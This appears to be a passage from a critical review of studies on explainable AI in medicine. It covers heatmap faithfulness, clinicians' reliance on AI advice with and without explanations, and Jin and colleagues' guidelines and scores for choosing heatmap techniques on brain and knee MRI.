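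Even fully correct heatmaps did not guarantee understanding. Of the 23 people who predicted well with them, 12 could state the AI's rule, nine described a different one and two reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned what to do with the heatmap without being able to put it into words. Across all four levels, 23 participants described only the highlighting, not the shape of the curve.

### What this does to the strong and weak claims

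The strong claim is true only if every gain in quality helps. Baer and colleagues found no sign that raising correctness from 55 to 70 percent helped, and the comparisons of existing heatmaps give further reason to doubt the claim. But their experiment also shows that large gains in correctness can help people who have nothing else to rely on. The correlational studies could easily have missed such an effect, so their results don't justify developers ignoring faithfulness.

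The weak claim has more support. Heatmaps that were at most 70 percent correct were almost useless in this task, as we would expect if explanations need a minimum quality to help. But the experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the poor ones did harm or just failed to help.

A developer also can't adopt 70 percent as her minimum. Baer and colleagues measured how much the highlighting overlapped with a feature they had planted. That measure is on a different scale from a deletion score, and nobody knows how current techniques would score on it. The minimum may also depend on the task. If the relevant feature were much wider than the highlighted region, the highlighting could move a long way and still fall within it.

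### Ratings of understanding and satisfaction

Baer and colleagues also asked participants to rate the explanations. In the group with 55 percent correct heatmaps, 37 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group scored close to chance on the test. With fully correct heatmaps, 59 percent agreed. Ratings correlated with test accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, at 0.28 to 0.43 depending on the question. At lower levels of correctness, most correlations were near zero.

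These correlations are imprecise because each group had about 50 people, and Baer and colleagues present them as exploratory. If the correlations hold up, ratings are least informative when an explanation is faulty, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) set out to show that almost any explanation raises satisfaction, whatever its quality. Online participants practised chess puzzles with an assistant that recommended moves. One group got no explanations, a second got uninformative ones, such as that the move was the most advantageous, and a third got ones that taught something reusable, such as that the move attacked the king and a rook at once. All participants then solved new puzzles without help.

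Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups, although the abstract presents an increase as demonstrated. Ratings of how well the assistant explained its moves did not differ significantly either. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. With about 30 people per group, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

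Test performance distinguished the informative explanations from the empty ones, but the questionnaire alone would have given no reason to prefer the informative ones. The test score, which rewards speed and few mistakes, averaged 0.129 with informative explanations, 0.102 with empty ones and 0.110 with none. Only the difference between informative and empty explanations was significant. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes, which could have affected the comparison.

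### Counterfactual metrics and what people like

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) tests whether computed scores at least match people's opinions. The researchers generated 85 counterfactuals for three prediction tasks: whether a mushroom is poisonous, a person's level of obesity, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each of 167 lay participants rated 12 counterfactuals on five questions, such as whether the explanation was understandable, plausible and satisfying. The researchers compared the average of the five answers with seven metrics, including how many features the counterfactual changed and how far it moved from the original case.

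Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the average rating (r = 0.31). The trust score measures how much closer a counterfactual lies to real cases of its new class than to those of any other class. The other six metrics had correlations below 0.1 in absolute value.

The correlations differed widely between tasks, which the overall figures don't show. For mushrooms, several metrics correlated negatively with ratings (−0.38 to −0.64), while for obesity some correlated positively (0.37 to 0.52). For heart disease, the only clinical diagnosis among the three, no correlation was significant. But there were only 25 heart disease counterfactuals, too few to reliably detect a correlation of 0.3, though enough for one of 0.5.

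Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people prefer fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity, but the direction of these preferences is uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so a lower number is a better rating. The published averages use that scale, and the researchers do not mention reversing it for the correlations. If they did not reverse it, the preferences run the other way, though the correlations would be just as strong and would still differ between tasks.

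Combining the metrics did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations with five kinds of prediction model, and on average every kind predicted the ratings of new counterfactuals worse than guessing the mean rating. This is partly because the samples were small, and a model with seven inputs easily overfits 25 or 30 examples. The counterfactuals also all came from one technique and got similar ratings, which left little variation to predict.

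Heatmap ratings show a similar gap. In *Mean Opinion Score as a New Metric for User-Evaluation of XAI Methods*, Yu, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2024) had 31 people rate heatmaps of distorted photographs and found only limited correlations between the ratings and insertion and deletion scores. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak (2026) trains a score directly on human judgements. Such a score can predict which explanation people will prefer, but it would inherit the weakness of the ratings in the chess experiment, where people rated empty and informative explanations about equally.

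### From lay participants to clinicians

None of these experiments tested clinicians, and medical knowledge could change the results in either direction. Baer and colleagues designed their task so that prior knowledge would be useless. But a doctor looking at a blood pressure trace knows that a sudden fall matters, and might find it even if the heatmap highlighted the minutes just beside it. In the bird experiment, wrong explanations did the most harm to people who knew little about birds.

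But the same knowledge could mislead the doctor about the model. If the model had relied on a stretch of missing readings, she might see the highlighting near the fall and assume the model had used the fall. Baer and colleagues' participants had no such expectations to mislead them.

The results of Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that people do better with heatmaps when they know the subject. On unaltered photographs of everyday things, the network alone was right 80.8 percent of the time, and people shown heatmaps were right up to 88.8 percent of the time. On dog breeds, which most lay people know less well, people did worse than the network alone, with or without heatmaps. The network and heatmap techniques were the same for both tasks. Results from lay people on an unfamiliar task may therefore underestimate how much a specialist would gain from the same explanation.

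Forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, is also closer to an auditor's task than a doctor's. A doctor normally sees the model's answer and has to decide whether to act on it. An explanation could help her decide even if she never learns to predict the model.

The warnings about ratings and unfamiliar formats probably carry over better than the numbers. Six of the clinicians in the heart failure interviews misread a table of counterfactuals, much as some of Baer and colleagues' participants seem to have misunderstood the heatmap. Physicians' ratings may still be useful for judging plausibility. A project on brain and knee MRI correlated them with a computed plausibility score.

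Researchers could repeat the experiment with clinicians by building a simulated model for real patient traces and shifting its explanations by known amounts. Baer and colleagues' simulated AI was always right, so they suggest varying whether the AI is correct separately from whether the explanation is. Clinicians would then sometimes see an explanation that accurately shows the model relied on a bad reason, such as a heatmap highlighting an X-ray's side marker, and the researchers could measure how often clinicians overruled the model.

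## Experiments on clinicians' decisions

An explanation helps if clinicians make better decisions with it than with the AI's prediction alone. To test this, researchers have clinicians judge cases with no AI, with the prediction alone, and with the prediction plus an explanation. Comparing the first two conditions shows what the prediction adds, and comparing the last two shows what the explanation adds. The test must also include some wrong predictions, unlike Brown and colleagues' survey, in which every alarm was correct.

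### Accuracy, acceptance and appropriate reliance

The simplest outcome is accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct. Researchers may also record how long each decision takes, since doctors have to spend time reading an explanation with every patient. A third outcome is how far clinicians move towards the advice. If they give a number before and after seeing the AI's estimate, researchers can calculate

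weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A doctor who puts the risk of sepsis at 20 percent, sees a score of 60 percent and settles on 50 percent has a weight of advice of 0.75, even if the score is badly wrong.

Suppose a hospital compares a risk score alone, the score with a SHAP chart, and the score with the chart and a written clinical explanation. If doctors' estimates move furthest towards the score in the third condition, the written explanation has made them more willing to accept the advice. To claim that it also improved their decisions, the hospital would have to show that their final estimates were closer to the truth. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* could not distinguish greater acceptance of advice from better judgement, because it too included only cases where the advice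 was correct.

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires two numbers, one for each kind of case, because an average can hide a decline in one of them. In this invented example, the AI is right about 80 patients and wrong about 20.

| Condition | Correct decisions when the AI is right (of 80) | Correct decisions when the AI is wrong (of 20) | Correct decisions in total |
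|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Prediction alone | 68 | 10 | 78 |
| Prediction and explanation | 74 | 6 | 80 |

The explanation raises the doctors' accuracy from 78 to 80 percent, but their errors on cases where the AI is wrong rise from 10 to 14. The doctors have become more willing to follow the AI in general and no better at telling when it is wrong. Whether the hospital should accept this tradeoff depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how often the AI will be wrong in practice.

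### A biased model and a heatmap that showed the bias

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians overrule a model when an explanation accurately shows that the model relied on a bad reason. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

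Participants reviewed the first two cases without AI to establish a baseline. In the next six, they saw a model's predictions, and 226 of them, assigned at random, also saw heatmaps. Three of the six cases used a standard model and three used a deliberately biased one. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density and left the lungs mostly unmarked.

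Baseline accuracy was 73.0 percent. The table gives the change from baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Prediction and heatmap | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. Given the width of the interval, heatmaps could have undone more than half of the harm, but even then clinicians would have done better with no AI. When clinicians saw no explanations, most of the harm came from a loss of specificity, according to The Hospitalist, meaning that they more often diagnosed a disease the patient did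 not have.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the faults in the heatmaps, which it considered obvious. The results do not show why so few did. Clinicians may not have looked at the heatmaps, or may have looked without knowing that the colours marked what the model had used. They may also have assumed that the model could detect something in the bones that they could not. Each problem would need a different remedy, and training people to read heatmaps would address only the second.

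This is a serious problem for developers who expect faithful explanations to protect patients from a faulty model. The heatmaps did what an auditor would want, and an auditor who saw dozens would probably have found the fault. A clinician who sees only three, while thinking about a sick patient each time, is in a much worse position to find it.

Later experiments with other designs have had similar results. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) tracked physicians' gaze during simulated care. The physicians looked at unsafe recommendations for significantly longer than at safe ones, so they seem to have noticed something unusual. But they did not look appreciably more at any of the four types of explanation on the screen, and an explanation cannot help physicians who do not consult it when they have doubts.

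### Explanations written by a language model

A written explanation might do better than a heatmap because it names the features the model supposedly detected. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared four displays for diagnosing skin conditions from photographs: a prediction and its confidence, shown alone or with a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. They tested 623 lay people, who had to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the disease from a much wider range.

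For the lay participants, the AI was always right about 10 of the 12 images. The table gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's output.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

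These real data show the same pattern as the invented example. The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, and the written explanation had the largest effect in both cases. It came first overall only because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been right on half of the images and people had reacted in the same way, written explanations would have lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and predictions alone by 3.0. If a developer ranked the four displays by average accuracy, the winner would therefore depend on the model behind them.

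The physicians' results were quite different. Without AI assistance, their first diagnosis was correct in 11.5 percent of cases, and assistance raised that share by 21.5 points across all displays. The gain was largest with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and smallest with written explanations (17.7 points), and wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a news report on the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, says clinicians performed best with no explanation. In the preprint, however, the difference between the prediction alone and the written explanation was not significant (p = 0.268), so these data don't show that explanations made the physicians less accurate.

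Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient to wrong advice. I put less weight on this than they do, because physicians who are right 11.5 percent of the time have little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would not change that figure.

 

Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong AI suggestions in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

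The physicians in the skin study also ignored a lot of good advice. The AI was right in roughly four cases out of five, yet the physicians' first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time with its help. When they were allowed three guesses, this rose to about 60 percent. Rejecting most advice protects a doctor from the AI's errors, but it isn't appropriate reliance, because the doctor also loses the advice that is correct.

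Xu and colleagues have a better comparison for the effect of expertise, because they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The measure of individual deference is less convincing. Participants count as deferential if all their correct answers came on cases where the AI was right. A physician who never looked at the AI and was right 11.5 percent of the time would miss two cases in a row with wrong AI advice 78 percent of the time, and would usually count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI, since weaker participants are more likely to miss those cases even if they don't defer.

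Half of the participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and half saw the AI's output first. Seeing it first tended to increase deference, most of all among physicians who got written explanations, whose deferential share rose by 19 percentage points. Measuring the weight of advice requires a first estimate, and asking for one may make clinicians more independent than they would be at work, where the prediction is often already on the screen.

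### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers kept GPT-4's errors in the outputs.

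| Output | Accuracy of GPT-4's first diagnosis | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Step-by-step reasoning beat the brief output by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and the ranked list by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3).

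Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the brief output, so better error correction can't explain the reasoning's advantage over the brief output. Part of that advantage probably came from GPT-4 making one fewer mistake in 20 cases when it reasoned step by step. Radiologists also followed its correct diagnoses slightly more often with the reasoning.

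The researchers tried to remove the first of these influences in two ways, with conflicting results. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still did better than the brief output (p = 0.016). When they kept only the cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 94.0 percent with the reasoning and 89.6 percent with the brief output, and they found no significant effect. They note that this second analysis drops the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. A hospital could reasonably conclude that the step-by-step output was the best of the three, but not that adding the same reasoning to a fixed diagnosis would improve its radiologists' decisions.

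Spitzer and colleagues counted a radiologist as following GPT-4 whenever the radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's, but they did not ask for a diagnosis before showing the model's answer. A radiologist who made the same mistake independently would therefore count as having accepted bad advice.

GPT-4's stated reasons could help a radiologist even if they were unfaithful, meaning GPT-4 didn't rely on them, because she can check them against the scan. If GPT-4 writes that a lesion has a calcified rim, for example, she can look for the rim.

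### Trust and what clinicians do

Many studies measure clinicians' trust in AI but not their decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, searched for experiments and surveys that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Only 10 of 778 articles qualified. Explanations increased trust in five and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, trust could rise or fall depending on how complex and coherent the explanation was.

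The count combines studies that measured different things. One asked 295 physicians whether they intended to use the system, while another used 13 physicians' confidence scores as a marker of trust. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and the search ended in March 2023, before most work on written explanations. Even a perfect version of this review would leave the main question open because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues warn, trusting incorrect advice can harm accuracy just as distrusting correct advice can.

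Hospitals want calibrated trust, which Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) define in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* as a match between how trustworthy a system is and how trustworthy its users think it is. By that standard, a fall in trust can be an improvement. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of decision experiments, describes two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice made clinicians trust the AI less.

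Clinicians may still accept AI advice that they trust less. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on the AI overall. A questionnaire about trust would have predicted the pilot participants' behaviour poorly, which is one more reason to doubt the self-reports that earlier surveys collected.

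### Mixed results and missing comparisons

The experiments' results are too mixed to support a general conclusion about whether explanations improve clinicians' performance. In the review of decision experiments, 13 studies measured performance. Five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect, and two found that explanations made it worse. This count doesn't account for the studies' size or quality, and a small study that found no effect may have missed one.

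Explanations can raise clinicians' average accuracy and still make some of them less accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 percent accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7 percent with explanations as well, a significant difference. Thirty-four improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse. Some of these changes must be due to chance, but a hospital that gave every doctor the explanations should expect them to help some more than others.

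Very few of these experiments could help a developer choose between SHAP and LIME. Jabbour and colleagues compared heatmaps with no heatmaps, and Xu and colleagues compared one heatmap technique with other forms of explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of the studies it reviewed as having a low risk of bias. The most rigorous of the eight compared LIME with another attribution technique and with counterfactuals, but its 118 participants were not experts. In another of the eight, heatmaps gave neurosurgeons no significant benefit over the prediction alone.

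Sample size is a large part of the reason. With 457 clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues could estimate the effect of heatmaps on decisions with the biased model only to within about 5 points either way. The difference between two heatmap techniques is probably smaller than the difference between showing a heatmap and showing none. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point difference with the same design, researchers would need more than 5,000 clinicians, about twelve times as many. They could reduce this number by giving each clinician more cases or by having everyone use both techniques, but a hospital choosing among ten techniques would still need to narrow them down with computed scores first.

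### Vignettes and real work

Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases or single images on a screen. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that physicians don't normally diagnose from a photograph without examining the patient or asking about her history. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment had no time limit. Clinicians on a busy ward have less time to read an explanation and more reason to accept the AI's output. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links over-reliance in a few studies to time pressure and to explanations that users found highly reassuring.

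Clinical practice has some protections that vignettes lack. A doctor can order another test or ask a colleague, and she will want to avoid the consequences of a mistake. She also uses the same software for months and could learn where it fails, although *Doctors vs. Algorithms* gives reason to doubt that she would. In that study, physicians treated a series of simulated patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a treatment. They could see from the recoveries that the classification made no difference, but most kept giving the treatment more often to the patients labelled as sensitive, even in an experiment where it worked for nobody. The physicians had no explanations, so the study doesn't show whether a good one would have helped them learn.

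AI errors are also rarer in practice than in most experiments. Half of the AI-assisted cases in Jabbour and colleagues' study used a biased model, and Dratsch and colleagues' simulated AI was wrong on 12 of the last 40 mammograms. A clinician whose software is wrong once in 200 patients has little reason to study its explanations each time. Researchers would have to follow thousands of decisions to see how she responds when it is wrong.

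## Sixteen heatmap methods tested for brain and knee MRI

A hospital that uses computed scores to narrow ten techniques to two or three has to decide which scores to use and how much say clinicians should have. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) wrote guidelines for this choice and tested 16 heatmap techniques against them in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*. In a forerunner of that study, *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) reviewed 102 papers that proposed or applied explanation techniques for medical images. Only 5 percent of the papers included both computed scores and an evaluation by physicians.

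### Form by need, technique by quality

Under the guidelines, a developer first finds out what clinicians can read and what fits their reasoning, and uses this to pick a form of explanation. She then measures the techniques that produce this form and picks one.

| Guideline | What it requires | How to check it | What it helps choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Clinicians can read the explanation without technical training | Show them sketches | Form |
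| Clinical relevance | It fits the way clinicians reason about a case | Interviews, prototypes | Form |
| Truthfulness | It reflects how the model reached its output | Deletion tests, synthetic data | Technique |
| Informative plausibility | It looks reasonable when the model is right and unreasonable when the model is wrong | Compare plausibility for right and wrong predictions | Technique |
| Computational efficiency | It appears within the time clinicians can wait | Timing | Technique |

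Truthfulness here means faithfulness. Clinicians choose the form of explanation before anything is measured, so the developer never has to compare the faithfulness of a heatmap with that of a similar case. The developer can also use other people's studies for this first stage, because what doctors say about heatmaps in general applies to every technique that produces them.

In the second stage, Jin and colleagues want developers to establish truthfulness before assessing plausibility, although staff at the US Food and Drug Administration have proposed a different order. Jin and colleagues treat truthfulness as a minimum, which requires only the weak claim that explanations below some quality are useless. But they also tell developers to optimise for it, which assumes something close to the strong claim, at least among heatmaps.

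### What neurosurgeons made of the heatmaps

To find out what clinicians need, the team surveyed 30 neurosurgeons using a prototype that grades gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from MRI scans. The prototype showed the model's answer and a heatmap, and the neurosurgeons rated how well the heatmap matched their own judgement. Five gave interviews and seven wrote comments. The clinical parts of the guidelines are therefore based on remarks from at most twelve people and on earlier literature.

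The neurosurgeons had no trouble understanding that a highlighted area was important to the prediction, but clinical relevance was more of a problem. According to Jin and colleagues, a doctor reading a scan first finds the important features and identifies each one, then reasons from them to a diagnosis. A heatmap shows only where these features are. The highlighted areas puzzled the neurosurgeons even when they agreed that those areas mattered. As alternatives, they suggested a description in radiologists' language, a simple scoring model or a rule.

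Heatmaps therefore only partly passed the first stage, and under a strict reading of the guidelines, the team should have gone back to look for another form of explanation. The team had chosen heatmaps on the advice of one neurosurgeon and because techniques for making them were available, and it kept them. Most developers would probably do the same, but clinicians' needs then had less influence on the form than the guidelines call for.

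### Turning the reading of several sequences into a score

An MRI examination usually produces several sets of images of the same tissue, called sequences, which each show different features. The glioma scans had four: T1, T1C (a T1 image taken with a contrast agent), T2 and FLAIR. Doctors don't give them equal attention. In the forerunner study, which surveyed six neurosurgeons, Jin and colleagues quote one who spent 90 percent of the reading time on T1C. They also quote a comment on a heatmap that picked out the tumour very well on FLAIR but scored 75 out of 100 because the neurosurgeon wanted it to put T1C first.

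From such remarks the team derived two requirements. A heatmap should show which sequence mattered most to the model, and it should highlight the right features within each sequence. The model's order of importance does not have to match the doctor's. The team combined the requirements in a plausibility score called modality-specific feature importance, or MSFI:

MSFI = Σₘ φₘ*s*ₘ / Σₘ φₘ

Here *s*ₘ is the share of the heat in sequence *m* that falls inside an expert's outline of the tumour, and φₘ is the weight of that sequence. The weights come from the model rather than from doctors. The researchers blank out the sequences in every combination, record the model's accuracy each time, and weight each sequence by the average change in accuracy it causes, much as SHAP does with a patient's features. They then rescale the weights to lie between 0 and 1.

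Suppose a model uses two sequences with weights of 1.0 and 0.5. In the first, 60 percent of the heat lies inside the tumour, and in the second, 20 percent does. The score is

(1.0 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (1.0 + 0.5) = 0.7 / 1.5 = 0.47

Swapping the two shares lowers the score to 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, because the heatmap is then more accurate on the less important sequence.

MSFI doesn't measure everything the neurosurgeons asked for. Each share is a fraction of the heat in its own sequence, so the total heat in a sequence doesn't affect the score. In the example, the heatmap could be ten times brighter on the second sequence than on the first and still score 0.47, though the neurosurgeon who wanted T1C first would surely mark it down. MSFI also penalises only heat outside the outline, so a heatmap with only one bright dot inside the tumour on each sequence would score a perfect 1. Jin and colleagues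 chose this rule because it works with rough outlines, whereas intersection over union needs exact ones.

MSFI had a correlation of 0.59 with the neurosurgeons' average ratings of 55 heatmaps. A simpler score, the share of all the heat that falls inside the tumour, had a correlation of 0.57. Weighting the sequences therefore added almost nothing to how well MSFI predicted the neurosurgeons' ratings.

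The neurosurgeons also agreed poorly with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.528, below the usual minimum of 0.667. Fleiss' kappa, another measure, was 0.009, but it is a harsh test for numerical ratings because it counts a 6 and a 7 as a complete disagreement. This disagreement is a good reason to compute plausibility with a fixed formula instead of asking a few doctors, but it also means there is no settled expert opinion for the formula to reproduce.

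### Measuring truthfulness

The team tested the methods on two tasks. The first was classifying gliomas as lower or high grade, using a public collection of 369 scans. Five copies of a network, differing only in their random starting values, averaged 89.5 percent accuracy, while always answering "high grade" would have scored about 79 percent. The second task was detecting a torn meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee, from three views. Those networks had an average AUC of 0.79 on the test scans. The glioma network has only six convolutional layers and both designs are old, so the results may not apply to the much larger models developers now use.

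The main measure of truthfulness was a deletion test with a built-in control. The researchers plotted the model's performance as they removed the highlighted parts of the scans, so a more truthful heatmap gives a smaller area under the curve (AUPC). They then shuffled the heatmap's values to random positions, repeated the test, and took the difference:

ΔAUPC = AUPC(shuffled heatmap) − AUPC(real heatmap)

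The control is needed because some techniques highlight much more of the image than others and could do more damage for that reason alone. For one glioma network, the area was 0.87 with shuffled heatmaps and 0.18 with heatmaps from Shapley Value Sampling, a slow way of estimating SHAP values, which gave a score of 0.68 (the figures are rounded). Feature Permutation, which swaps parts of the image between patients, scored −0.02, no better than its shuffled version.

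Two further tests also measured truthfulness. One used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, to compare the order of the sequences by total heat with their order by φ. This tests the requirement that MSFI does not cover.

The other test used synthetic tumours, round for lower grade and irregular for high grade. The shape matched the grade every time on T1C and 70 percent of the time on FLAIR. When the researchers made the two sequences contradict each other, the trained network almost always relied on T1C. Because they knew what the network used, they could use MSFI to measure truthfulness here, with a weight of 1 for T1C and 0 for everything else.

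The table shows six of the 16 techniques. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes.

| Technique | Deletion score, glioma | Deletion score, knee | Order of sequences, glioma | MSFI, synthetic tumours | Seconds per glioma heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.53 | −0.04 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 2 |
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 449 |
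| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 2,205 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.48 | −0.05 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | Not tested | Not computable | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| Occlusion | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 1,713 |

On gliomas, the best deletion scores were around 0.5. It is hard to say whether that is good because, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, no benchmark exists and the necessary level of truthfulness may depend on the task. The control, a shuffled heatmap, is also fairly easy to beat. Shuffling scatters the deletions across the scan, which leaves the outline of a tumour visible, so a heatmap that removes a solid block from roughly the right area should do better. Moving the whole heatmap to another part of the brain would be a stricter control.

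None of the 12 techniques tested on knees did better than chance. A score of zero is a clear failure, even though the knee and brain scores are on different scales. The knee scores are based on AUC, which started at 0.79 and would fall to 0.5 with guessing, so even a perfect heatmap could hardly score above 0.3.

The ranking of methods on gliomas did not predict their ranking on knees (tau = 0.24, p = 0.31). Jin and colleagues conclude that a method's performance may be specific to the task, which may be right, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The average knee scores all lay between −0.05 and 0.00, and they varied by about as much between copies of the same network. If the knee ranking is mostly noise, it would not match the glioma ranking even if performance did not depend on the task.

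The disagreement between tests on the glioma task is more troubling. The methods' rankings on synthetic tumours were almost uncorrelated with their rankings by deletion on real patients (tau = −0.05) or by the order of sequences (0.08). SmoothGrad put the sequences in the right order more reliably than any other method, yet it came second to last on the synthetic tumours. Guided Backpropagation did well on all three tests, but I would not give much weight to its lead on the synthetic tumours, because it tends to trace edges and the two kinds of synthetic tumour differed in outline.

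Jin and colleagues conclude that none of the 16 techniques is suitable for clinical use. The deletion scores support this well for the knee networks, but for gliomas it is a judgement, because the researchers had no pass mark to apply. A hospital that adopted the guidelines in full would still have to set its own pass mark.

Speed rules out fewer techniques than the table suggests. Half an hour is too long for a doctor to wait at the screen, but in non-urgent cases the hospital could compute the heatmap before she opens the scan.

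### Why plausibility should not pick the technique

Doctors naturally check a prediction by judging whether its heatmap makes sense, which works only if heatmaps look worse when the model is wrong. Suppose a model grades 100 gliomas and gets 90 right. Technique P highlights the tumour every time. Technique Q highlights it for 81 of the 90 right predictions and 3 of the 10 wrong ones. P is more plausible on average, because it highlights the tumour in 100 percent of scans and Q does so in 84 percent. But a doctor who takes a second look whenever the heatmap misses the tumour would re-examine no scans with P and catch no errors, while with Q she would re-examine 16 scans and catch 7 of the model's 10 errors.

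A developer who selected techniques by plausibility would choose P. Jin and colleagues forbid selecting this way because a technique chosen to look reasonable may persuade doctors to accept wrong predictions. Under the guidelines, a developer scores plausibility after a technique has passed on truthfulness, to test whether plausibility gives information about the model's errors. An untruthful technique can also lead a doctor to reject a correct prediction because the heatmap makes no sense. One neurosurgeon Jin and colleagues interviewed would not trust a model that relied on areas outside the tumour, but found it reassuring that the heatmap revealed this.

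The researchers compared MSFI scores for right and wrong predictions. They ran this test on all 16 techniques for reference, although they considered it less meaningful for those that had failed on truthfulness. On gliomas, six techniques had significantly higher scores when the model was right. Occlusion had the widest gap, with a median of 0.55 for right predictions and 0.24 for wrong ones, but the two ranges still overlapped so much that a doctor could not have told from a single heatmap whether the prediction was right.

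Tumour grade also explained part of the difference, because heatmaps scored higher on high-grade tumours. Within high-grade predictions, only Occlusion and a related technique, Feature Ablation, still showed a significant difference between right and wrong predictions, and within lower-grade predictions no technique did. On knee MRI, heatmaps for right and wrong predictions scored nearly the same with every technique.

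These tests had so little data that they could easily have missed a modest difference. A network that is 89.5 percent accurate makes about eight errors on a test set of roughly 74 gliomas, and the five copies of the network all used the same patients.

For gliomas, MSFI rose with the probability the model gave its answer, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.60. But a doctor can see that probability without a heatmap.

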